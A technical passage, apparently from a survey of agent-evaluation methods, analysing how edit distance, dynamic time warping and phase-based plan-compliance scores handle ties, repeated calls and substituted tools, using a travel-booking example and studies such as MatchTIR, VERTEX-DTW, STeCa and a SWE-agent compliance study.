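An agent that follows a plan may well vary less than the agents in this study, which had only a short general prompt. To get a baseline for such an agent, an evaluator could give it the same plan ten times and compare the runs with one another as well as with the plan. This baseline doesn't apply if the agent writes a new plan on each attempt, because the runs could differ greatly even if each matched its own plan perfectly.

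When a model's runs on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% for less consistent combinations of model and task. Arguments varied more than tools, with an average consistency of 0.69, but this variation had no clear relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, and much of it was, such as "Alice" versus "alice". But a wrong booking date is also a variation in an argument, so the finding doesn't justify skipping date checks.

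Yagubyan also suggests that a monitor could compare only the first two calls with a reference, because 60% of the divergences began there. Many of the runs had only two or three calls, so they had little room to diverge later. For the travel plan, such a monitor would catch the agents that book before checking the policy but miss the other five runs, including those with the second ticket and the booking for the wrong day.

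## When several alignments are equally good: an audit of 1,586 trajectory pairs

The run with two bookings, S C B B R, has an edit distance of 1 from the plan, S C B R. Deleting either the third or the fourth call gives the plan, but the choice changes the alignment, which shows which booking was planned and which was extra.

An evaluator who reports only the distance can ignore ties between alignments, but identifying where the agent left its plan requires choosing one. The software usually makes this choice during the traceback, when it works back through the completed table of distances to recover a single alignment. If two routes are equally short, the result depends on how the code breaks ties.

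The swapped run, S B C R, has three best alignments, each with two edits. Depending on the alignment, the agent booked too early, checked the policy too late, or made two wrong calls in a row. The first two describe the same mistake, but the third would mislead a developer, because the agent made every call in the plan.

Comparing arguments settles the tie if only one of the two bookings has the right date, but not if both were for 12 May.

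### Locating departures early or late in a run

Zhang and colleagues measured how often such ties matter in the same audit that found undeserved perfect scores on Earth-Bench. They reanalysed data from Raj and colleagues (2026), who had compared pairs of agent runs, one on an original task and one after a change such as shuffled headers, so the reference is another run rather than a plan or a gold trajectory. Raj and colleagues gave later edits more weight because they considered some early uncertainty normal but thought late deviations suggest unreliable execution. Their conclusions therefore depend on where the edits fall.

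In the audit, an edit's position is the share of the run's calls that come before it. In S C B B R, an edit at the first booking has position 0.4, because two of the five calls come before it, and an edit at the second has position 0.6. For runs with several edits, the audit uses the average of their positions. An average below 0.40 counts as early, and one above 0.50 counts as late.

Its program finds the earliest and latest possible averages without listing every alignment:

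1. For each cell of the distance table, it computes the fewest edits still needed to reach the end.
2. It keeps a step from one cell to the next only if the step's own cost plus the edits needed afterwards equals the edits needed before it. The steps that remain make up all the best alignments.
3. It passes through these steps again, recording the smallest and largest possible sums of edit positions.
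4. It divides both sums by the edit distance, since every best alignment has that number of edits.

Repeated calls can make the range wide. Suppose the reference has four searches and a booking, and the agent makes five searches and a booking. Any of the five searches could be the extra one, so the departure could be early or late, at a position anywhere from 0 to 0.67.

Raj and colleagues released 1,699 pairs of runs from software repair and database tasks, and 1,586 of these had a nonzero distance. For 55.9% of the 1,586, two tracebacks with opposite preferences gave different labels. In a stricter test, the range included both early and late positions under two ways of measuring position for 47.5% of pairs.

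These averages combine two agents with very different results. The audit's detailed results imply that about 67% of the pairs from Codex, running GPT-5 mini, could be called either early or late, compared with about 6% of those from OpenHands, running Kimi K2. Codex supplied two-thirds of the pairs, so the total depends heavily on the mix of agents.

The likely reason is that the Codex runs repeat the same action more often. Across all pairs, the share of the most common action had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the width of the range. When Zhang and colleagues gave every action the same name as an extreme test, the ambiguous share rose from 48.8% to 93.0% of the pairs they could compare. The main analysis used only tool names, so if an agent does most of its work through one general tool, such as a command line, reading a file and deleting it count as the same action. Comparing arguments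 would probably remove many of these ties.

Raj and colleagues made a claim about early or late deviations for three of the 13 combinations of agent, task set and change. The table gives the audit's detailed results for these three.

| Agent and task set | Change | Pairs | Published claim | Possible average position | Pairs that could be early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Spider2-DBT | Header shuffle | 64 | Early | 0.21 to 0.82 | 79.7% |
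| Codex, SWE-bench | Linear MCP | 499 | Early | 0.30 to 0.75 | 70.1% |
| OpenHands, Spider2-DBT | Header shuffle | 64 | Late | 0.51 to 0.68 | 14.1% |

A different tie-break could reverse both claims about Codex, but the claim about OpenHands holds. The audit's main text gives slightly different ranges, including one for OpenHands that starts at 0.498, just below the threshold for "late" but far from "early".

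The average reaches either end of these ranges only if every tie goes the same way, which would be unlikely if a program broke ties at random. But a program that always prefers the same kind of step can push every pair in the same direction, and averaging over more pairs doesn't remove that bias. The published average for Codex with shuffled headers was about 0.217, close to the earliest possible value. We can't tell from the edit distance whether Codex really deviated that early or later.

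Zhang and colleagues changed one part of their method after seeing results. They had first measured an edit's position just after the edit, but switched to just before it when they found that Raj and colleagues had measured it there. The change raised the ambiguous share from 44.6% to 47.5%. The same two claims could be reversed under both measurements. Moving the thresholds by 0.05 in either direction gave ambiguous shares between 43.2% and 49.4%.

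### Comparing an M3-Bench trajectory with itself

M3-Bench has the same problem, although it doesn't use edit distance. It finds the one-to-one pairing of calls with the greatest similarity, then calculates its order and grouping scores from that pairing. Zhou and colleagues describe the pairings as "deterministic, auditable correspondences", but a program can return the same pairing every time even when others are equally good.

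Suppose a reference and an agent both make the same search in step 1 and again in step 2. The program could pair the searches that occur in the same step, which gives an Order Consistency of 1. It could also pair the agent's first search with the reference's second, and the agent's second with the reference's first. The total similarity is the same because the calls are identical, but the only pair of matches is now in the opposite order, so Order Consistency is 0.

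Zhang and colleagues compared a real reference trajectory for one medical task with itself and found 32 pairings tied for best. Across these pairings, Order Consistency ranged from 0 to 1, Step Coherence from 0.43 to 1, and Merge Purity from 0.31 to 1. An agent that reproduced the reference perfectly could therefore get the worst possible score for order. Its coverage and precision would still be 1, since all 32 pairings match every call.

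The problem affected 14 of the 213 trajectories in the version released with the paper and 10 in a later version. All 10 involve repeated calls to a tool that generates PowerPoint files. Because the repeated calls are in the reference, the problem can affect even an agent that makes the call once. The program can pair that call with any of the identical copies, which may be in different steps.

M3-Bench does not release the models' runs, so Zhang and colleagues could not check whether ties changed its rankings. Large changes seem unlikely because only about 7% of trajectories are affected, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between models on one of these scores would be hard to trust.

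### Ties in training rewards: MatchTIR

Ties can also change what a model learns. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, train tool-calling models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the choices that earned above-average rewards more likely. Many earlier methods gave every step of an attempt the same credit. MatchTIR instead pairs the agent's calls one to one with a gold trajectory and rewards each call according to its similarity to its partner. For two calls to the same tool:

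similarity = (1 + overlap in parameter names + number of correct values) / (2 + number of reference parameters)

The overlap is the Jaccard index, so it is 1 when the names are the same. If a booking has a destination and a date, the booking for 13 May scores (1 + 1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.75. Calls to different tools have a similarity of 0, and an unmatched call scores 0 in the main experiments.

In the double-booking run, only one of the two bookings can be matched, so the five calls score either 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The total is 4 either way, but MatchTIR also gives each turn a credit equal to its reward plus later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn. Leaving aside the reward for the final answer, the second booking's turn gets 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 in the first case and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in the second. If the model's other attempts all have a credit of 1.4 at that turn, this part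 of the training signal discourages the second booking in the first case and encourages it in the second.

To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues ran the released 4-billion-parameter model four times on each of 200 tasks, half of which had a repeated tool name in the reference. Of the 495 runs with two to eight calls, 93 (18.8%) had ties that could change a call's reward by at least 0.1. These runs affected 20 groups of four attempts, and in 14 of those groups a different tie-break could reverse the sign of some turn's credit. With new tasks and random seeds, the same was true of 14 of 22 affected groups.

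Identical calls caused many of the ties, but different calls also tied. If the reference books 12 May and an agent books 13 May and then 14 May, both of the agent's calls score 0.75. Zhang and colleagues found ties that mattered in 29 of the 408 runs in which every call was different.

A tie in one attempt can also change the credit for another, because training compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose three attempts earn 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 at some turn, and the fourth earns either 0 or 1 depending on how a tie is broken. The average is then 0.5 or 0.75, so the attempt with 0.6 is above average in the first case and below it in the second.

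MatchTIR's released code sorts possible pairs by similarity and leaves ties in the order the agent made the calls, so earlier calls are favoured. This makes sense for the double booking because the second ticket gets no credit. But if an agent's first call failed and it repeated the same call successfully, the failed call would get the credit. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order in which the program considered the calls, every run's total reward stayed the same, but some credit changed sign in 13 of the 20 groups.

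None of this shows that ties harmed the trained model. The turn-level credit described in the paper depends on a setting that is off by default, and the public quick-start instructions don't appear to turn it on. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed training without it, signs could change in 6 of 20 groups. After they excluded identical calls and tool errors, 7 groups remained, and signs could not change in any of them. They don't know whether Qu and colleagues turned the setting on.

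They also did not train a model with a different tie-break. For 11 cases where a tie in one attempt could reverse the sign of another attempt's credit, they calculated how much ties changed the update to one small set of the model's parameters. The median angle between the alternative updates was about 11 degrees, and no angle reached 45. In a later comparison of every possible tie-break on 15 tasks, the median was 25 degrees and one angle was 162 degrees, nearly a reversal. Most of the updates therefore pointed in broadly similar directions, and training over many tasks may average out much of the difference.

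The method performed well despite the ties. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9 across three benchmarks, compared with 34.9 when trained only on final answers. *HiDiffTIR* (2026), a more recent training method, uses MatchTIR as a state-of-the-art baseline. But a developer who inspected the credit for a single call to see what the model was learning could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

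### Which scores ties can change

Every best alignment has the same edit distance, because that is the quantity the alignment minimises. Ties therefore cannot change the distance or any score calculated only from it and the sequence lengths. They also cannot change a training reward based only on the total distance, like Elkoussy and Perez's.

| Score or statement | Can a tie change it? |
|---|---|
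| Edit distance, with or without an adjustment for length | No |
| Length of the longest common subsequence, and the F1 score based on it | No |
| Coverage and precision from a pairing with the most matches | No |
| Total reward in MatchTIR's one-to-one matching | No |
| Reward for a particular call | Yes |
| Which call was extra, missing or changed | Yes |
| Whether the agent departed early or late | Yes |
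| Order Consistency, Step Coherence and Merge Purity | Yes |

Exact match and the prefix score are also safe, because they compare calls position by position and have no alignment to choose.

### Reporting a range or declaring the tie-break

One remedy is to report the range over all the best alignments. For the double booking, the evaluator would report one extra booking, at the third or fourth call. Finding the range for the average position of edits takes about as much computation as finding the distance itself. The range for Order Consistency is harder to compute because the metric depends on pairs of matches, so Zhang and colleagues had to list the tied pairings. They advise evaluators who can't compute an exact range to report a random sample of tie-breaks with its sampling error, or to draw no conclusion.

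Research on equally good alignments predates AI agents. *Optimal alignments of longest common subsequences and their path properties* (Lember, Matzinger and Vollmer, 2014) studies the highest and lowest of the best alignments between two sequences. The problem also arises in process mining, which compares logs of business processes with models of how the work should go. *I Will Survive* (Raun and Awad, 2022) notes that equally good alignments can lead to inconsistent interpretations, but leaves the problem out of scope. *Technical Report with Proofs for A Full Picture in Conformance Checking* (Bär, Wynn and Leemans, 2025) gives proofs for a method that summarises all the equally good alignments.

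For training, Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a turn's credit only if its sign is the same under every tie-break. In the 20 affected groups, this rule would keep 76% of the nonzero credits, compared with 33% for discarding every credit in any group where a sign could change. They don't test whether training this way produces a better model.

The other remedy is to choose a tie-break and state it. *Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (2019) does this with an order of preference intended to produce more matching steps. On the swapped run, preferring more matches would rule out the misleading alignment with two wrong calls, which matches only S and R. The other two alignments match three calls each, so they would still be tied and the evaluator would need another rule.

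Declaring a tie-break rule makes results reproducible, but a finding that agents depart early may still be a result of the rule, so the evaluator should have a reason for choosing that rule. When a user has approved the plan, it makes sense to pair each planned call with the earliest successful call that fits, as long as the total number of edits stays at the minimum. The second booking is then the departure, because the user already had the approved ticket.

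## Dynamic time warping: comparing web-agent runs of different lengths

Edit distance pairs calls one to one, so only one of the two bookings in S C B B R can match the planned booking. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets both match it, because it matches every element of each sequence with one or more consecutive elements of the other. Engineers used DTW in the 1970s to recognise spoken words, where a drawn-out vowel is still the same vowel, but repeating a tool call can matter much more than drawing out a vowel.

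### How DTW differs from edit distance

As with edit distance, a program fills in a table. Let c(i, j) be the cost of matching the run's i-th call with the plan's j-th call, and let D(i, j) be the lowest total cost of matching the first i calls of the run with the first j calls of the plan. Then:

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

D(0, 0) is 0, and the other entries in row 0 and column 0 are infinite because every call needs a partner. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025), a robotics paper, lists three constraints on the matching:

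1. Boundary: the two first elements match each other, and so do the two last elements.
2. Monotonicity: the matching never goes back to an earlier element in either sequence.
3. Continuity: it moves forward by at most one element at a time in each sequence, so it leaves no gaps.

Edit distance adds 1 for every inserted call, whatever the call is. DTW pairs an extra call with the call in the other run that one of its neighbours is paired with, and adds the distance between the two. Repeating a call therefore adds nothing if the original was an exact match.

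*Binary Dynamic Time Warping in Linear Time* (2021) gives an equivalent definition that makes this easier to see. You may duplicate elements of either sequence without penalty until both have the same length, then add up the differences position by position. DTW is the smallest total you can get. Duplicating the B in S C B R gives S C B B R, which is the double booking.

The table uses a distance of 0 between two calls to the same tool and 1 otherwise. Where several matchings tie for the lowest total distance, it shows one of them.

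| Run | Calls | Edit distance | DTW | A cheapest matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | 1 | 1 | X shares the planned C |
| Skipped call | S B R | 1 | 1 | The planned C shares the run's S |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | 2 | 2 | B matches the planned C, and C the planned B |
| Repeated call | S C B B R | 1 | 0 | Both bookings match the planned B |
| Changed argument | S C B R | 0 | 0 | Every call matches its counterpart |
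| Substituted call | S C H R | 1 | 1 | H matches the planned B |
| Early stop | S C | 2 | 2 | C matches the planned C, B and R |

If the evaluator also compares arguments, both distances become 1 for the changed-argument run. The double booking's DTW distance stays at 0 as long as both tickets are for 12 May.

With these costs, the two distances can differ only if some call occurs more than once in the run or the plan. An evaluator could therefore compute both and inspect the runs where they differ.

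### Polling, retries and second tickets

Ignoring repetition makes sense when the number of calls depends on something outside the agent's control. For example, the plan might list one check that a payment has cleared, but the agent might check ten times. The edit distance is 9 even though the agent did what the plan intended, while the DTW distance is 0. The same applies to a search that the agent retries after a timeout, or to a planned step such as "search for flights" that takes one call per airline.

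DTW can also help when two sequences go through the same stages at different speeds. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate customers in conversations with sales agents. They score how interested the customer seems at each turn and use DTW to compare the simulated scores with a real customer's. When they replaced DTW with turn-by-turn matching, the F1 score for predicting which customers would leave their contact details fell from 79.4 to 77.6.

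But repetition matters when each call has a lasting effect. For example, deleting the oldest backup twice destroys two backups. DTW can also miss an omitted call. If the plan lists two refunds for two customers and the agent issues only one, the DTW distance on tool names is still 0.

The repeated calls don't have to be next to each other. An agent that books a flight, sends the receipt, then does both again (S C B R B R) is at an edit distance of 2 from the plan but a DTW distance of 1, the same DTW distance as an agent that adds one weather check.

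The Sakoe–Chiba band, a common restriction on DTW, allows matches only between elements whose positions differ by at most w. It can't catch the double booking. The run is one call longer than the plan, so w must be at least 1 for the last calls to match, and that also allows the second booking to match the planned one, which is one position away.

Chen and colleagues add a penalty for differences in length. With D for the DTW distance, n for the length of the simulated sequence and m for the length of the real one, the main part of their reward is:

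exp(−α · (D + β · |n − m|) / m)

The constants α and β set how strongly each difference counts. If both are 1, the double booking gets 0.78 instead of a perfect 1. The seat upgrade gets only 0.61 because it counts as both a mismatch and extra length. The formula was not designed for tool calls, and here it scores the double booking higher than the upgrade.

For the travel agent, it would be better to penalize repetition for tools that change something, but not for tools that only look things up. The evaluator could add 1 to the distance whenever a call that changes something shares its partner with the call before it. Polling would still add nothing, an extra weather check and the second ticket would each add 1, and the seat upgrade would add 2. The evaluator would need to remove failed calls first, so that a retry after a failed booking didn't count as a second purchase.

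### Why DTW is not a true distance

Jain (2018) points out in *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* that DTW lacks two properties people expect of a distance. Two different sequences can be at distance 0, as the plan and the double booking are. DTW also breaks the triangle inequality. The plan is at distance 1 from the run that holds a seat, S C H R, but the double booking is at distance 2 from that run because both of its bookings are mismatches.

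An evaluator therefore can't use the differences between an agent's runs to calculate their minimum average distance from a plan. For example, if an agent books ten times in one run and holds a seat in another, the runs are 10 apart, but their average distance from the plan is only 0.5.

How often this happens depends on the data. In an experiment with numerical series, *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) found violations in 15% to 20% of triples of random walks but none in two other kinds of series. Jain's repair makes the distance unaffected by repetition, which is more consistent but would make a second ticket even harder to detect.

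### VERTEX-DTW for web agents

DTW seems to be rarely used directly on tool-call logs. *Agent WARPP* (2025), which evaluates how well agents follow workflows, uses exact match, the longest common subsequence, precision and coverage. *RealGUINoise* (2026) compares GUI agents' runs with and without realistic on-screen disturbances, using an edit distance modelled on word error rate, the speech-recognition measure.

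The closest example is an older score for agents that use a web browser. Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks such as finding a driving time or adding a product to a wishlist. They wanted to measure the quality of a run separately from whether it completed the task. Their score, VERTEX-DTW, works as follows:

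1. GPT-4 produces three reference runs for each task.
2. An embedding model, like M3-Bench's sentence encoder, turns each step into a vector.
3. DTW aligns the agent's steps with those of a reference, using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) as the cost.
4. The program computes a similarity for each matched pair and multiplies it by 1/(1 + |i − j|), where i and j are the steps' positions. It then subtracts a baseline obtained from an agent that always gives up immediately, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.
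5. It averages the results over the matched pairs and keeps the highest score among the three references.

The fourth step partly undoes the warping. If we ignore the baseline and give identical steps a similarity of 1, the double booking scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8, because the second B and the R are each one position later than their partners and so count half. Repeating the flight search instead (S S C B R) is harmless, but it scores only 0.6 because the repetition comes earlier and shifts more calls.

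Patel and colleagues also write that a step can't match again once it has a partner. But DTW gives every step a partner, so when the runs have different lengths, at least one step must have more than one.

A bigger concern is that the references are GPT-4 runs rather than gold trajectories. GPT-4 could solve only about 14% of WebArena tasks at the time, so most of these runs probably failed, and an agent could score well by failing in the same way. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that human references would make the score much more reliable.

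They used it to compare a base model with versions fine-tuned on data that the model had generated itself:

| Training data | Tasks completed | VERTEX-DTW |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.14% | 0.35 |
| Attempts at the benchmark's tasks | 8.87% | 0.38 |
| Both kinds | 9.36% | 0.35 |
| Invented tasks and solutions | 6.16% | 0.28 |

The VERTEX-DTW score reflected a real decline in the model trained only on invented tasks. That model's runs were about 1.6 times as long as those of the highest-scoring model, and it made about 3.9 times as many invalid actions. But the model that completed the most tasks had a VERTEX-DTW score no higher than the base model's.

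### How similar descriptions hide a substituted tool

If the penalty can only be 0 or 1, holding a seat instead of booking it gets the same penalty as any other substitution. If the penalty is computed from embeddings, it depends on the wording. The descriptions "reserve a seat on a flight" and "reserve a seat on a flight for 24 hours" are nearly identical, so their similarity might be 0.9. The penalty would then be 0.1 instead of 1, even though the user may end up without a ticket.

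Edit distance could use the same penalties for substitutions, but it would still add 1 for each extra call. DTW removes that penalty too. If the agent books 12 May and then 13 May, the second booking adds almost nothing because it nearly matches the planned one, whereas comparing the arguments exactly would add 1.

This leniency is useful if the agent holds a seat while it asks for approval and then books it, because the hold and the booking together carry out one planned step. But the embedding can't distinguish this from an agent that holds several seats and never books. Evaluators can guard against this by assigning the full cost whenever the tool names differ, unless they have listed the tools as acceptable substitutes. M3-Bench's matching similarly pairs only calls to the same tool.

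A newer version of VERTEX makes repetition completely free. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, a report on a system that supervises coding agents, use this cost:

cost = (1 − similarity) × (1 + 0.5 × difference in relative position)

The position penalty now multiplies the mismatch, so a perfect match gets no penalty wherever it occurs. DTW makes up 40% of the final score, and the other 60% measures whether each item has a good match anywhere in the other sequence. The double booking would get a perfect 1 on both parts. Dinu and Zeba apply the score to descriptions of software rather than logs of tool calls, and listing a feature twice in a description does no harm.

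Their score also has no fixed value for unrelated sequences. If every similarity is 0, two lists of equal length score 0.2, but a one-item list compared with a nine-item list scores 0. Dinu and Zeba warn that the scores are not probabilities or proof of correctness.

### Normalised DTW in training

Longer sequences can accumulate more cost, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STeCa*, adjust for length. For a run of n steps and a reference of m:

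normalised DTW = D(n, m) / √(n² + m²)

With a distance of 0 for matching steps and 1 for differing steps, this gives 0.16 for the seat upgrade, 0.45 for the early stop and still 0 for the double booking. Two runs of equal length with nothing in common get 0.71.

Research on robot navigation uses the same name for a different formula. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines it as exp(−DTW/(m · d)), where d is how close to the goal the robot must finish. The best score under this formula is 1, not 0 as in STeCa. The survey also describes a version that gives a score of 0 to any run that ends too far from the goal.

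STeCa trains agents to correct their mistakes in simulated household tasks. When an action lowers the estimated chance of success, a language model writes a reflection and replaces the action with the expert's. STeCa then uses DTW to adjust the training rewards. The agent's own successful run gets a reward of 1 − η · d, where d is its normalised DTW distance from the expert's run and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A corrected run gets 1 + η · d, where d is its distance from the mistaken run, so larger corrections get higher rewards.

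Wang and colleagues intended the first reward to discourage unnecessary exploration, but repeating an identical action doesn't increase the distance. An agent that opened the same cupboard four times could still get the full reward.

The trained model completed 70.9% of tasks on average, compared with 69.6% without this stage of training. DTW probably explains little of that difference. On ALFWorld, one of the two benchmarks, η was 0.01, so the distance could change a reward by at most 1%. Yet this stage raised task completion by 2.2 and 1.2 percentage points on ALFWorld's two test sets, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 on VirtualHome's, where η was 1.

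### Whether warping makes a score more informative

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, directly tests whether warping improves a metric's relationship with success. It scores 12 robot-control models by checking whether situations that a model represents as similar also involve similar arm movements. It compares the movements both with DTW and moment by moment, without warping.

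For movements of 220 time steps, warping raised the average score by 34.1%, but the correlation between the score and the models' success rates was 0.610 with warping and 0.617 without it. Across all ten movement lengths, warping changed the correlation by between −3.2% and +0.6%. It raised every model's score by a similar proportion, so it barely affected how the models compared.

The result may not carry over to tool calls. Xie and colleagues tested DTW only on movements with the same number of time steps. Arm positions also change gradually, and recording one twice has no consequences. To find out whether warping helps with tool calls, an evaluator could score the same runs with DTW and with edit distance, and check which better predicts the problems users report.

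## Scoring a coding agent against the plan in its prompt

An agent fixing a bug may edit the code and run a test ten times, even if its plan has only one step for each. Dynamic time warping would allow for this repetition, but Liu and colleagues use a simpler method in their study of a coding agent. They sort the calls into broad phases of work, then score the run on which phases occur and when each first occurs.

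The study covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, using four language models and eight versions of the plan. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real issues in software projects.

### Sorting calls into phases

The standard plan has four phases: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. A program labels each call using these rules:

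- Reading files or listing directories is navigation.
- Creating or running a new test before the first edit to the application's code is reproduction.
- Editing the application's code is patching.
- Creating or running a new test after that edit is validation.
- Running tests that were already in the project is regression testing, which is not in the standard plan.
- Anything else, such as checking which packages are installed, is "general".

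Two authors labelled 320 calls by hand without seeing the program's labels. Agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99. This statistic is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. But the sample contained only the first call in each planned phase, so we can learn little from it about whether the program misses some phases or mislabels later calls.

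Other scoring rules could also be reasonable, despite the high agreement. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of coding agents, counted running a project's existing tests after a patch as validation. The newer study counts the same call as a departure from the plan, even though it describes the practice as useful.

The rules also fix part of the order. A new test counts as reproduction if it comes before the first patch and as validation if it comes after, so reproduction, patching and validation can't first occur in the wrong order. In a run that contains all four phases, only navigation can be out of place.

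### The compliance score

Let Φ be the set of m phases in the plan and A the set of phases in the run. The score combines three ratios:

- phase compliance = |Φ ∩ A| / m
- order compliance = L / m, where L is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of the phases' first positions
- phase fidelity = m / |Φ ∪ A|

Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three scores. Phase compliance is coverage computed on distinct phases. Phase fidelity falls when the run contains phases that are not in the plan, but the number of calls in those phases doesn't affect it.

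L is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order. In one of the paper's examples, the plan's order was navigate, reproduce, patch, validate. The agent began with a reproduction test at step 1, first navigated the code at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. If either navigation or reproduction is left out, the remaining three phases are in the planned order, so L is 3 and order compliance is 3/4. If the run contains no unplanned phases, its overall score is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.91, even though the agent's patch did not fix the bug.

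Multiplying phase compliance by phase fidelity gives |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ ∪ A|, the Jaccard overlap between the plan and the run. The overall score is therefore the cube root of the product of Jaccard overlap and order compliance. The cube root makes poor runs look better. An agent that only navigates and patches has carried out half the plan, but it scores 0.63.

Skipping a phase lowers the score twice, because order compliance also divides by the number of phases in the plan. Order compliance can therefore never be higher than phase compliance. But one row of the published results has 0.77 for order compliance and 0.72 for phase compliance, so either a number is wrong or the program doesn't follow the formulas exactly.

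The travel runs score as follows if each tool counts as its own phase:

| Run | Calls | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Skipped call | S B R | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Repeated call | S C B B R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
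| Changed argument | S C B R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Substituted call | S C H R | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Early stop | S C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Broader phases would hide more errors. If the flight search and the policy check both counted as "looking things up", the agent that never checked the policy and the one that checked it after booking would both score 1.

Phase fidelity might also fail to penalize the seat upgrade. When Liu and colleagues added regression tests to the plan, phase fidelity was 1.00 for every model, so "general" calls apparently don't lower it. An evaluator who labelled the upgrade "general" would give that run a perfect score.

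### What first occurrences leave out

The double booking scores 1 because the second booking can't change the time of the first. The score is designed to allow repeats, since a difficult bug can take several attempts. In one compliant run, the agent patched the code, validated the patch, edited the code again to handle some unusual cases and reran the test.

Other repeats are a bad sign. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a run in which SWE-agent tried and failed to edit the same file 183 times, until it reached its spending limit. The phase score counts 183 edits the same as one. It also seems to count failed edits as patching, because the edit at step 8 in the example above failed and was still counted. An agent could therefore get full credit for the patch phase without changing any code.

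An agent can also score 1 if it validates a patch, then edits the code again and submits it without another test. The 2025 paper found that successful runs almost always ended in validation, whereas failed ones often ended while the agent was still locating the bug or patching. Requiring a test after the last edit would catch runs that end with an untested change.

Using first occurrences has the advantage over in-order matching that it penalizes a booking made too early. The run B S C B R passes an in-order match despite its unchecked first booking, but scores 0.91 with first occurrences.

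### Did compliant runs fix more bugs?

On SWE-bench Verified, with the standard plan, successful runs by Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had higher compliance than failed ones (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032). Compliance was also higher in successful runs by DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) and lower in those by GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285), but chance could easily explain both differences. The DeepSeek-R1 result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold after a Holm correction for testing four models.

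Compliance and success are also partly linked by construction, because an agent can't fix a bug without editing code. A run that ends before the patch phase therefore fails and has low compliance. This probably matters most for DeepSeek-R1, since the 2025 paper had already found that many of the model's runs ended early because of incorrectly formatted responses.

Issue difficulty may confound GPT-5 mini's results. The model often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was presumably also more likely to fail. Compliance could therefore correlate with failure even if following the plan helped on every issue. A fairer test would compare runs by the same model on the same issue, as Lee did when studying unusual tool choices.

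### Eight versions of the plan

Changing the plan and seeing what happens avoids some of these problems. The table summarises the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Plan in the prompt | Effect on the number of issues fixed |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | (Baseline) |
| No plan | Fell for all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Fell for all four models |
| No validation phase | Fell a lot for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
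| Regression tests added at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for the DeepSeek models |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose for all four models |

A plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance with the standard plan, yet its performance dropped the most without it. The reminders helped all four models fix more issues, but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Either the reminders helped in some way other than by raising compliance, or the compliance score is too coarse to show the change.

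Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this. When the plan lacked a reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format in 349 cases. It made similar errors in 413 cases when the plan added a summary at the end, so its performance seems sensitive to any change in the prompt. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small provide better support. Their performance fell only slightly without a plan, probably because they follow similar steps by default, but it fell more when the plan omitted reproduction.

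Small differences between plans could easily be noise. Over three attempts with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini got the same result each time on 401 of 497 issues, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on only 287. Moving patching before reproduction raised the number of issues DeepSeek-V3 fixed from 191 to 196, but the gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for variation between attempts.

Following the plan sometimes did harm. Without a plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 issues that it had failed to fix with one, though only 4 to 16 of these remained after the check for randomness. In the cases the team inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write an incorrect reproduction test, after which it repeatedly patched the code and failed tests. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Skipping the test would be a sensible departure from the plan, unless the model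 reproduced the fix from its training data.

Under the reordered plan, an agent that disobeys can score higher than one that obeys. An agent that follows the plan by patching first and writing a test afterwards scores 0.83, because the published rules count that test as validation and reproduction is therefore missing. An agent that ignores the new order and writes a test before patching scores 0.91, because it has all four phases with only one out of place. These scores assume that the program used the published rules for this plan, and the paper doesn't mention any others.

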